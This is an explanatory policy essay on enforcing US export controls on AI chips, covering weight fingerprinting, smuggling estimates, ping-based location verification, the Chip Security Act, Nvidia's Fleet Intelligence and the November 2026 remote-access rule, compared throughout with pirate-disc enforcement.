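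Even a perfect match shows only which chips generated the starting values. A company could start a model on one kind of chip and train it on another, although it is hard to see why it would. DePue estimates that each training run used 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, in most cases for two to three months, assuming that the same hardware did both jobs. He uses a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per active weight for each piece of training text, then divides the total by the chips' speed, which he assumes is 35% of their peak. The same calculation gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek had disclosed.

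The weights also don't show where the chips were. Kasanmascheff reports that in July a White House official accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and of using GB300s in Thailand. A fingerprint would be the same in both cases, although the first would involve moving hardware and the second could be rental. All of DePue's central estimates exceed the roughly 330 advanced chips that trigger the new rule on remote access, so the rule would now cover a company renting that many abroad. At the time of training, the company's legal position would have been much less clear.

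### Whether this is mould matching for models

DePue's method, like the work of IFPI's laboratory, finds a mark that the maker left in the product unintentionally and compares it with a reference made on known equipment. But disc examiners could match a disc to one particular mould, and so to the plant that owned it. DePue can only identify a family of chips, of which Nvidia has sold vast numbers, which is like tracing a pirate CD only to a make of press.

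Investigators of a pirate disc were trying to find the unknown plant that had pressed it. DeepSeek and Moonshot put their names on their models, so a regulator instead wants to know whether the company had equipment that it was not supposed to have. Identifying the chip family is often enough for this. If BIS knows that it has licensed no Blackwell chips for a company, a Blackwell fingerprint justifies questioning the company's suppliers and cloud providers.

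Fingerprints can also implicate the wrong company, because a model built on another inherits its starting values. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more training, in which case the six models represent five training runs. A small firm that adapted K3 could publish a model with a Blackwell fingerprint without ever having used a Blackwell chip. Similarly, the mastering code appears on every disc made from the same glass master, whoever pressed it.

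Developers can probably remove this mark more easily than disc pirates could disguise a mould. They could generate the starting values on an ordinary processor, overwrite the unused rows before release, or stop publishing weights. Before DeepSeek released V4, a US official told Reuters that the company was expected to remove technical traces of American chips from its next model, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. DeepSeek evidently did not remove this one from V4-Flash or V4-Pro, perhaps because it didn't know about it. DePue found no recognisable pattern in the later V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have removed it deliberately, but a different way of setting the starting values would have the same effect.

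The method may be more useful for research than for enforcement. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's site, a large public library of AI models, and found no public sign of which chips were used to train more than 40% of them. Most of those models' developers have nothing to hide, so they have no reason to remove traces of the chips from the weights. Now that the method is published, a company training on smuggled chips has both a reason to remove those traces and a description of what to remove.

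## Finding a chip after it is sold

A pirate CD sold for a few dollars, and its buyer usually kept it. When enforcers found one on a market stall, they wanted to know which plant had pressed it and who was selling it. They gained little by tracing the rest of the batch to buyers' homes, because the plant had already committed the main offence and could press another batch the same night.

With AI chips, the offence often comes after a lawful sale, and each chip is valuable enough to be worth pursuing. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a deal, first reported by Bloomberg, in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million, or about $37,000 each, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Several chips would fit in a suitcase, and any buyer with a data centre could use them for years. An investigator who finds a diverted chip a year late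 can still prevent much of its use.

BIS has trouble following chips once they leave the exporter. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave two reasons in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Factories outside the United States make most of the chips that American companies sell abroad, so American police have less chance to spot or stop a diverted shipment. A chip may also pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user, and someone can divert it at each sale. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man whom they accuse of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

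US officials have also secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of chips that they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Officials have to pick those shipments in advance, so the method is better for building a case against a suspect than for tracking hundreds of thousands of chips.

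### How many chips smugglers take

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Nobody has counted the chips, but indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research group, and at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have used those cases to build statistical models that allow for undiscovered schemes.

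The result depends heavily on how much smuggling stays hidden:

total = known diversion ÷ (1 − hidden share)

Suppose the known cases came to 50,000 chips. The total would be 100,000 if half of all smuggling stayed hidden, and 500,000 if 90% did. Feldgoise used these two percentages to explain why the estimates are so uncertain.

Epoch AI has also estimated that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. This share is harder to estimate than the number of smuggled chips because it also depends on how much compute China gets from its own chips and from legal imports.

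C4ADS, an American non-profit organisation that gets most of its money from the US government, looked for smuggling in records instead of modelling it. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. Tom's Hardware gives the sums involved:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, often within larger contracts. An earlier C4ADS study had found $6.48 million of such purchases over several years.
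- Traders sent $13.4 million of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. One Hong Kong company handled $8.7 million of chips in a single day in March 2025, shortly before the US tightened its controls.
- A company with opaque ownership, already under US scrutiny, imported $4.6 billion of chips.

The sums for universities and trans-shipment total about $22 million, which would buy only about 700 chips at $30,000 each, roughly the price of each of the 56 chips. C4ADS counted only records that named the chip, and smugglers have good reason to leave the name out. The $4.6 billion would buy about 150,000 chips at the same price, but it is the value of the company's imports, which were not necessarily diverted.

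Nvidia has responded to such estimates by saying that the diversion found in recent court cases came to less than 0.5%. Its spokesperson concluded that smuggling was "a nonfactor", The Vanguard USA reports. The percentage depends on the total Nvidia used. In one of those cases, a New York broker pleaded guilty over the diversion of $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, which is about 1.2% of Nvidia's revenue for the year to January 2026. That amount would be less than 0.5% only if total sales were above $500 billion. Nvidia may have counted several years of sales, or left out the parts of a server that other companies make.

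Cases still under investigation could raise Nvidia's figure considerably. El Español, citing Reuters, reports that a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore firm under investigation, may have arranged at least $7.5 billion of chip shipments to Chinese companies. If investigators confirm it, that case would be three times as large as the New York one. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese report, links to headlines from 3 December 2026 reporting that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged that some chips were diverted to China.

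### Timing a signal

Location verification means checking where a chip is after sale, by inspection or by signal. GPS can place a device within a few metres, but its signals are weak indoors. They can also be faked with about $200 of equipment, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank IAPS. Phone masts and Wi-Fi routers can place a device within a few hundred metres, but a chip would typically need an antenna to detect them, and their signals can also be manipulated.

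IAPS preferred a method now usually called ping-based location verification, which adds timing to attestation. A reference server in a known place measures how long the chip takes to return its signed answer, then calculates the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

greatest distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

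If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip over fibre in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. That circle includes all of peninsular Malaysia but no part of mainland China. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. Radio and laser links are about 50% faster than fibre, so a cautious inspector could widen the circle to 1,500 kilometres, which still excludes mainland China. If a server in Kuala Lumpur also gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of that city.

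A slow answer is much less informative. An answer that takes 45 milliseconds to reach Singapore could come from Shanghai or from a congested network just across the strait in Johor. A chip's owner can also delay its answers, but can't make them arrive faster than the speed of light allows. The method therefore works well for confirming that a chip is where it should be, but poorly for finding a missing one.

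IAPS thought software alone could soon show that a chip is outside a banned country, and put the cost of setting up and running such a scheme for several years at under $1 million. Finding an unknown chip's location was harder, and IAPS listed several unsolved difficulties. It expected location estimates to be precise to between about 10 and 1,000 kilometres, depending on the technique. CSET's more recent figure is about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

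Location checks need to be most precise near borders. If a data centre is 150 kilometres from a banned country, a reference server beside it would need to receive a chip's reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is across the border. Each millisecond that equipment or an indirect cable adds to the round trip extends the radius of the area where the chip could be by 100 kilometres. A regulator would therefore need trusted servers near any site close to such a border, and IAPS warned that deciding where to put them is not trivial.

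### What timing cannot show

A chip that is switched off, faulty or still in its crate does not respond to the reference server, and the server cannot determine why. If 1% of 100,000 chips were out of service on an ordinary day and smugglers took 500 others, the number of unresponsive chips would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. An investigator might notice that many of them came from the same building and stopped responding in the same week. But a broken cooling system would produce the same pattern, so somebody would have to visit the site to find out what had happened.

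A chip's response to a timing check also doesn't show whether the chip is in use, since an idle chip could respond as well as a busy one. Nearly 60% of the chips that Lava, the Israeli security firm, found through open monitoring pages were idle when it looked, according to The Vanguard USA.

A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for a US company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass a location check in either case, as any rented chip would.

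Physical access to the chip also weakens the method. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary who has the chip may be able to extract the key that signs the answers. They propose identifying each chip by its hardware fingerprint instead, and report re-identifying chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

### The CSET study

Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the available ways of checking a chip's location in 2026. They grouped them into five categories:

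- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools, which operators use to keep track of their own machines
- geolocation, by GPS, by the networks a chip connects to, or by timing a signal

Methods of locating chips were judged on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. Lava's doubts about the internet addresses it found in China show why network-based location did badly.

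The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two methods that had passed with the number of diverted chips each would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any scenario. The results depend on the ranges the team chose for its inputs, but because timing did at least as well in every scenario, the finding does not depend on one favorable assumption.

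Inspecting 500 sites a year at $10,000 a visit would cost $5 million a year, while IAPS estimated that a timing scheme would cost less than $1 million over several years. That estimate probably leaves out the cost of following up suspicious results, which would often require a visit. Feldgoise says that timing has serious limitations and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for that follow-up work. He expects location checks to give BIS leads and make smuggling more expensive, but considers it impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter.

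CSET advised BIS to initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. Congress has been working on a more permissive list.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require AI chips sold abroad to have a way to show that they have not been diverted. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a further version to the annual defence bill.

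Huizenga's version covers data-centre AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Each must have a "chip security mechanism", which can be any of the following:

1. periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
2. periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
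3. ping-based location verification
4. any other method that the Commerce Department decides can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

The department could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. A company relying on its own statements would have to keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Such statements are not among the methods that passed CSET's test, so the department could accept a company's word where CSET would want a visit or a signal.

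The version also lets the department record the location and current end user of every exported chip and require companies to supply that information. This would amount to a registry of exported chips, but the department would not have to create one. Chips inside the United States would not be covered.

The department would have to report to Congress within 210 days of the Act becoming law on which mechanisms it planned to use. Draft regulations would be due after 270 days and a final rule after a year. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, those dates would fall in late July, late September and the end of December 2027.

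The May 2025 bill set shorter deadlines than the committee's March 2026 version, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post that disclaims any legal expertise. The June amendment kept the longer deadlines.

| Step | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting chips that a check fails to clear | Within 180 days | Within one year, and optional |
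| Commerce Department assesses stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce Department requires stronger mechanisms | Compulsory | Optional, up to two years after its assessment |

In the worst case, stronger mechanisms would not become compulsory until about four years after the Act became law. The reporting rule was still compulsory in the March version, so the June amendment weakened it further. A year should be enough to introduce basic checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS report by Avellar and others, lists methods that governments could introduce in about that time.

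The Act is now close to passing. By early November the Senate's defence bill included it, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to agree to keep all three in the final package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the three bills had changed little. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

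### The word "periodic"

Rehman objects mainly to the word "periodic" in the first mechanism on the list. An owner who knew that an audit came every January could move incriminating equipment off the site beforehand. Rehman argues that inspections have to be random or come at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections do. Disc regulators reached the same conclusion about pressing plants.

The owner of a rogue disc plant who had advance notice of an inspection could remove the evidence overnight, such as a stamper for a title the plant had no right to press. The owner of a data centre that had sold its chips would instead have to replace what was missing, by getting the chips back from China or borrowing others within a few days. An inspector with a list of serial numbers could tell that borrowed chips were the wrong ones.

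Chips are easier to sell undetected when audits are predictable. An owner who passed an audit in January and expected the next one a year later could sell the chips in February, and the buyer could use them for 11 months before the next audit. If audits came at random times, the owner could not count on that gap, even if they were no more frequent on average.

The word "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, and the Act leaves the details to Commerce Department regulations. Congress could have settled the matter by adding a word such as "unannounced". Rehman also wants the record of exported chips to be compulsory, partly because a future treaty on AI might need it for verification.

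### Feasibility, security and privacy

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, adds a commercial objection. In 1998 he voted to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that customers would avoid American chips for similar reasons.

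Nvidia's representatives seem to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed technical safeguards with them, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said they never put anything in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster wants the Act to pass, so he is not a neutral source, but his account fits what Nvidia did a few weeks later.

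Tech Policy Press argues that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale because it would need vast infrastructure, international cooperation and intensive checking. That is a fair objection to a system that follows every chip continuously and interprets what it finds, but the Act would accept a yearly count at the site, which companies already know how to do.

Customers may also worry about what else the software does. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, replies that timing checks would reveal only a chip's approximate region, not the models or data on it. It adds that chip operators already monitor far more, including each chip's temperature and power use. This is a good answer for the timing data but less reassuring about the optional government record, because a list of who holds every exported chip would be commercially valuable and an obvious target for spies.

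Foreign buyers might fear that Washington would one day use the software to switch off their chips. IAPS suggested in 2024 that regulators might later disable or slow down chips whose location they could not verify, but Congress has kept this idea out of the Act. Huizenga's version states that nothing in it directs the department to require a "kill switch" or any physical change to a chip. This does not ban the department from requiring one, since the same passage leaves its other enforcement powers untouched.

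Any extra software could also introduce flaws that attackers might use, as Nvidia's monitoring tool did. The June text tells the department to study this risk when it assesses stronger mechanisms, but that assessment could come a year after the basic mechanisms become compulsory.

### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025 Nvidia described software that could show data-centre operators where their chips were. It was optional (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*). Nvidia made the software, called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in 2026. Operators install a small program on each server, and Nvidia shows them how busy their chips are and warns them of faults and overheating.

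According to CafeF, the program collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay. It signs them with the certificate Nvidia builds into each chip and sends them to Nvidia's verification server. Nvidia and BIS can then check whether the chips are still at the data centre named on the export licence.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, unlike Amazon or Microsoft, which sell many other cloud services. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips and that it would continue to check customers' sites in person. Voltgrid News reported that Nvidia gave no start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the company had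 not disclosed how it would enforce the requirement or penalise providers that ignored it.

The 100,000 chips are less than a quarter of the 450,000 that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. The new requirement will presumably add many more chips, but it would not cover universities that buy chips for their own use or trading companies that resell them without switching them on.

A dishonest provider could also install the program only on the chips it kept. If it bought 5,000 chips, sold 1,000 and enrolled the rest, Fleet Intelligence would show 4,000 chips in the right place. Somebody would notice the missing 1,000 only by comparing the enrolled chips with the provider's purchases, and Nvidia would need the sales records of server builders and distributors to do that. IAPS recommended combining timing checks with a chip registry, which would make it much harder to fake locations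 on a large scale.

Companies may accept tracking if it lets them buy chips that they otherwise could not. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, a report on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET. The Act would have the Commerce Department consider looser export rules for countries where chips have security mechanisms, and IAPS hoped that location checks would reduce the need for broad bans. Richard Rudometkin, whose company, International Computer Concepts, sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, complained to Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that the Commerce Department's new rules put honest customers who had already passed screening through another layer of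 compliance. But he said that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence helped to win approval, "by all means, we're going to do it".

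## Telling permitted use from forbidden use

An inspector who finds a chip in the right building still doesn't know what it is being used for. With a pirate CD, an inspector could get most of the evidence by playing it and asking the rights holder whether anyone had permission to copy it. But a chip looks the same whatever it computes, and once its memory is cleared, it holds no record of its last job.

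Examining a disc also might not reveal that a plant had pressed more copies than were ordered. Suppose a record company orders 10,000 copies of an album and the plant presses 12,000, selling the extra 2,000 itself. All 12,000 come from the same stamper, carry the same SID codes and play the same music, so an inspector has to look for evidence of the extra copies in the order book or the plastic deliveries.

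Inspectors of AI chips would nearly always be in that position. Suppose a hospital group uses 1,000 H100s to read scans by day, and at night a contractor uses them to train a model for a company that US rules bar from buying such chips. An inspector who arrives at noon finds the right chips in the right place, analysing X-rays. The overnight logs show heavy use, but they would look much the same if the hospital's own researchers had been training a model to spot tumours. The inspector needs to know whose model it was, how much computation went into it or what it was for.

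The number of chips also matters. At 35% of peak speed, the efficiency DePue assumed for Chinese training runs, 1,000 H100s running 12 hours a night would perform about 1.5 × 10²² operations each night. They would need 669 nights to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for models with high-impact capabilities. A cloud company with 10,000 idle chips would need 67 nights.

### Four ways to define forbidden use

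Rules can forbid use according to who the user is. Under BIS guidance of 31 May 2026, summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), a company headquartered in China needs a licence to receive advanced chips even at an office in another country. Officials can often check a company's headquarters in company registers, without examining a chip. But such a rule forbids harmless work by a barred company and permits dangerous work by everyone else, and a barred company can evade it by using a front company.

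A quantity limit is easier to check because inspectors can count chips or hours. The Bureau of Industry and Security used one in January 2026 when it capped sales of H200-class chips to China at half of US volume. But someone has to choose the number, and it is only a proxy for harm.

A test based on purpose comes closest to what governments worry about. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. But purpose is the hardest thing to observe. A model trained on chemistry papers might help to design medicines or poisons, and its developer may not have decided what it is for.

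Rules can also apply to what the chips produce, as disc law did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the United States never enforced, controlled the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Testers can run a model, much as an inspector could play a disc, but they need access to it. Someone could also copy the model before they test it, so the test may come too late. The bureau dropped this control in November 2026.

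### The November 2026 control on rented compute

The rule that replaced it depends on both the user and the quantity of compute, with one narrow exemption based on purpose. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the site gives, or will give, barred companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is barred if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case.

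The threshold in H100s depends slightly on rounding. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. People who round the speed down to 989 get 15,824:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758.3

On that figure, 758 chips are just below the threshold and 759 are over it. An analysis in the National Law Review (2026) uses 15,832 per chip, which puts 758 chips over the threshold at 12,000,656. The difference doesn't matter in practice, because H100s usually come in servers of eight, and on either figure 94 servers are under the threshold and 95 are over it. The same analysis puts the threshold at 334 B200s, 223 B300s, or five racks of 72 B200-class chips.

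The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new allowance. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that the new allowance was fairly small, since training or running the leading models takes thousands of chips or many more.

TPP measures capacity, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. At 35% of peak, a Chinese company that rents 750 H100s for a year performs about 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations and stays below the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a week performs about 1.7 × 10²³ and exceeds it. A customer can also cross the threshold without renting more chips if the operator replaces 700 H100s with 700 B200s, which raises the total from 11.1 million TPP to 25.2 million.

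#### Adding up sites and customers

BIS adds together the access that all barred companies receive at a site. Ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would take an operator over the threshold, though none of them could train a very large model on its share. BIS also combines "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that operate as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. A digital connection is enough to link sites. An operator with 500 H100s for Chinese customers at each of five linked sites is providing 2,500 chips, more than three times the threshold.

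If the sites are truly separate, each falls below the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The advice is legitimate, but a dishonest operator could also learn from it what to conceal, since two sites can share work over a network connection that looks much like any other. A customer able to train a model across chips from several unrelated companies could also rent 700 from each.

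#### Changes of use

Suppose a data centre operator in Japan buys 2,000 H100s for local customers, and a year later leases 800 of them to a Chinese retailer for a chatbot. The chips have not moved or changed owner. According to WilmerHale, BIS treats the change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", export law's term for handing an item to someone else in the same foreign country. The operator therefore needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

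Jones Day notes that a supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this. Operators already serving barred companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS warned that those who continue without one could "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not specify which prohibition these licences would lift, so an operator may struggle to work out what permission to request.

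#### What suppliers must ask

The supplier must obtain the data centre's records of screening its customers, including whether Chinese or other barred owners control any of them directly or indirectly. If the operator cannot or will not provide these records, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping.

A customer's ownership alone does not settle whether its use is permitted, because the rule also covers customers that train or supply models for a barred company, according to Holland & Knight. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes the practical question as who ultimately benefits from the computing.

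These checks reveal the names, owners and rental volumes of a data centre's customers, but not their code or data. Operators may object that the customer list is a trade secret and that chip sellers, some of which have cloud interests, should not see it. An independent auditor could review the list and give the supplier only its conclusion, but the supplier would then need to persuade BIS that the conclusion was sufficient. Intermediaries that lie are a harder problem. A Singaporean company with Singaporean owners can pass every ownership check while training a model for someone in Shenzhen, and its computing bill would look the same if it were training the model for itself.

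The only exemption based on purpose covers commercial recommender systems and excludes anything that generates new content. This limit could be hard to police for a company like ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. McGuire said that large AI data centres were being set up in Brazil for ByteDance and others. A data centre that only chose which video to show next could qualify for the exemption, but not if it also trained a chatbot. Both jobs use the same kind of chip, and an operator could switch between them overnight. BIS has not said how it would detect such a switch.

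### Whether earlier rentals were lawful

BIS also says that some rentals were illegal before the rule existed. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. Many companies understood this to mean an entity that received the chips. In November 2026 BIS wrote that the phrase had always covered data centres where a barred company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning it used more than half of the total compute. BIS told companies in violation to report themselves.

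This test and the new threshold can lead to opposite results. A site with 1,000 H100s that rented 600 to a Chinese company would have broken the old rule, as BIS read it, but falls below the new limit of 12 million TPP. A site with 10,000 H100s that rented 4,000 to a Chinese company would have complied with the old rule but now exceeds the limit by a factor of five.

BIS's earlier statements and actions weaken its case. It advised in January 2009 that renting out computing capacity fell outside export controls, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Its May 2025 warning treated training for Chinese companies as a sign of possible weapons work, which would have been odd if such training was already forbidden. BIS had also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand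 its authority to regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet. It would have had less reason to ask if it already had that authority. The House passed the bill, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has statutory authority for every part of the new rule.

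BIS has a reasonable argument when a Chinese company found the site, signed the lease and in effect paid for the chips before anyone ordered them. The 2009 advice concerned the service of providing computing power, whereas the 2023 rule concerns the shipment of chips, and in such a case it makes sense to conclude that the exporter shipped the chips for that company. The argument is much weaker for an operator that bought chips for general use and later found that most of its customers were Chinese.

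### Data centres inside the United States

The new control does not apply to chips in American data centres, because nobody has exported them. An American cloud company would therefore need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company from a site in Malaysia, but not from one near Washington. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by US companies.

McGuire calls this a "huge loophole" and predicts that Chinese companies will move their rented computing from Johor to Northern Virginia. ChinaTalk estimates that renting supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute, so the incentive to keep renting is large. McGuire believes the Commerce Department could close the loophole under its existing powers. His forecast depends on American operators having spare chips and accepting the political risk of such customers, which some may not.

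Forbidden use of chips in Virginia is arguably less worrying than in Johor, Malaysia. American officials can serve a court order on a company in Virginia, seize its records and cut off a customer, while in Malaysia they depend on the local authorities. But they would first have to know which company to investigate. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs by those customers. It had not completed the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later.

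### Megaspeed

In the inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, much depends on whether the offence is moving chips or using them. Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, a figure from Bloomberg's review of trade records, and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed*. Even if half the money went on servers and networking, the rest would have bought about 75,000 chips at $30,000 each, roughly 100 times the new threshold in H100s.

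An inspector could check whether chips went on to China by visiting Megaspeed's data centres with a list of serial numbers. If every chip was there, the diversion case would fail, but the visit would reveal nothing about Alibaba's use of them. The inspector would need leases, bills and usage logs for that. On BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, the legality of the rentals could depend on whether Alibaba took 45% or 55% of a site's compute, and "much of it" could mean either. McGuire thinks the government could now pursue Megaspeed on this basis.

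Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation but has not charged the company, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, citing the risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorised users. One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

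McGuire argued that the listing would have almost no effect, because the department left out the designation that would extend it to goods made abroad with American technology, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. The listing adds a presumption that BIS will refuse a licence. The article's reading seems better for Nvidia's best chips, though Megaspeed may still be able to get less powerful foreign-made ones.

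Neither view changes what Megaspeed can do with the chips it already has, because the list restricts supply. Malaysia's response may matter more, because rented servers need a building and power, and NextShark reports that the government will tell data centres there not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

### Declaring training runs

Governments can also ask developers to declare the computation itself. Three laws have used the number of operations in a training run to decide who must report.

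| | US executive order, October 2023 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Main duty | Tell the federal government about current and planned training, security and test results | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that the model will | Publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state |
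| Status | Revoked January 2025 | Duties began August 2025; the Commission's power to fine began August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |

Using 10,000 H100s at 35% of peak performance, a developer would take about 33 days to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations and 11 months to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. With the most chips that the November export rule allows barred companies, it would take about 440 days and 12 years. The reporting laws cover very large projects by anyone, whereas the export rule restricts fairly small ones by particular users.

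None of the three laws forbids a training run because of its size. The American order came closest to a production declaration, because it required developers to report their plans as well as their results. California does not require developers to tell the state how many operations they used. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

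The EU presumes that a model above its computation threshold poses systemic risks, but the developer can argue that it does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. This partly answers the objection that computation is a poor measure of danger because better methods let developers build more capable models with fewer operations. The Commission can also change the threshold, but it would have to keep up with those methods.

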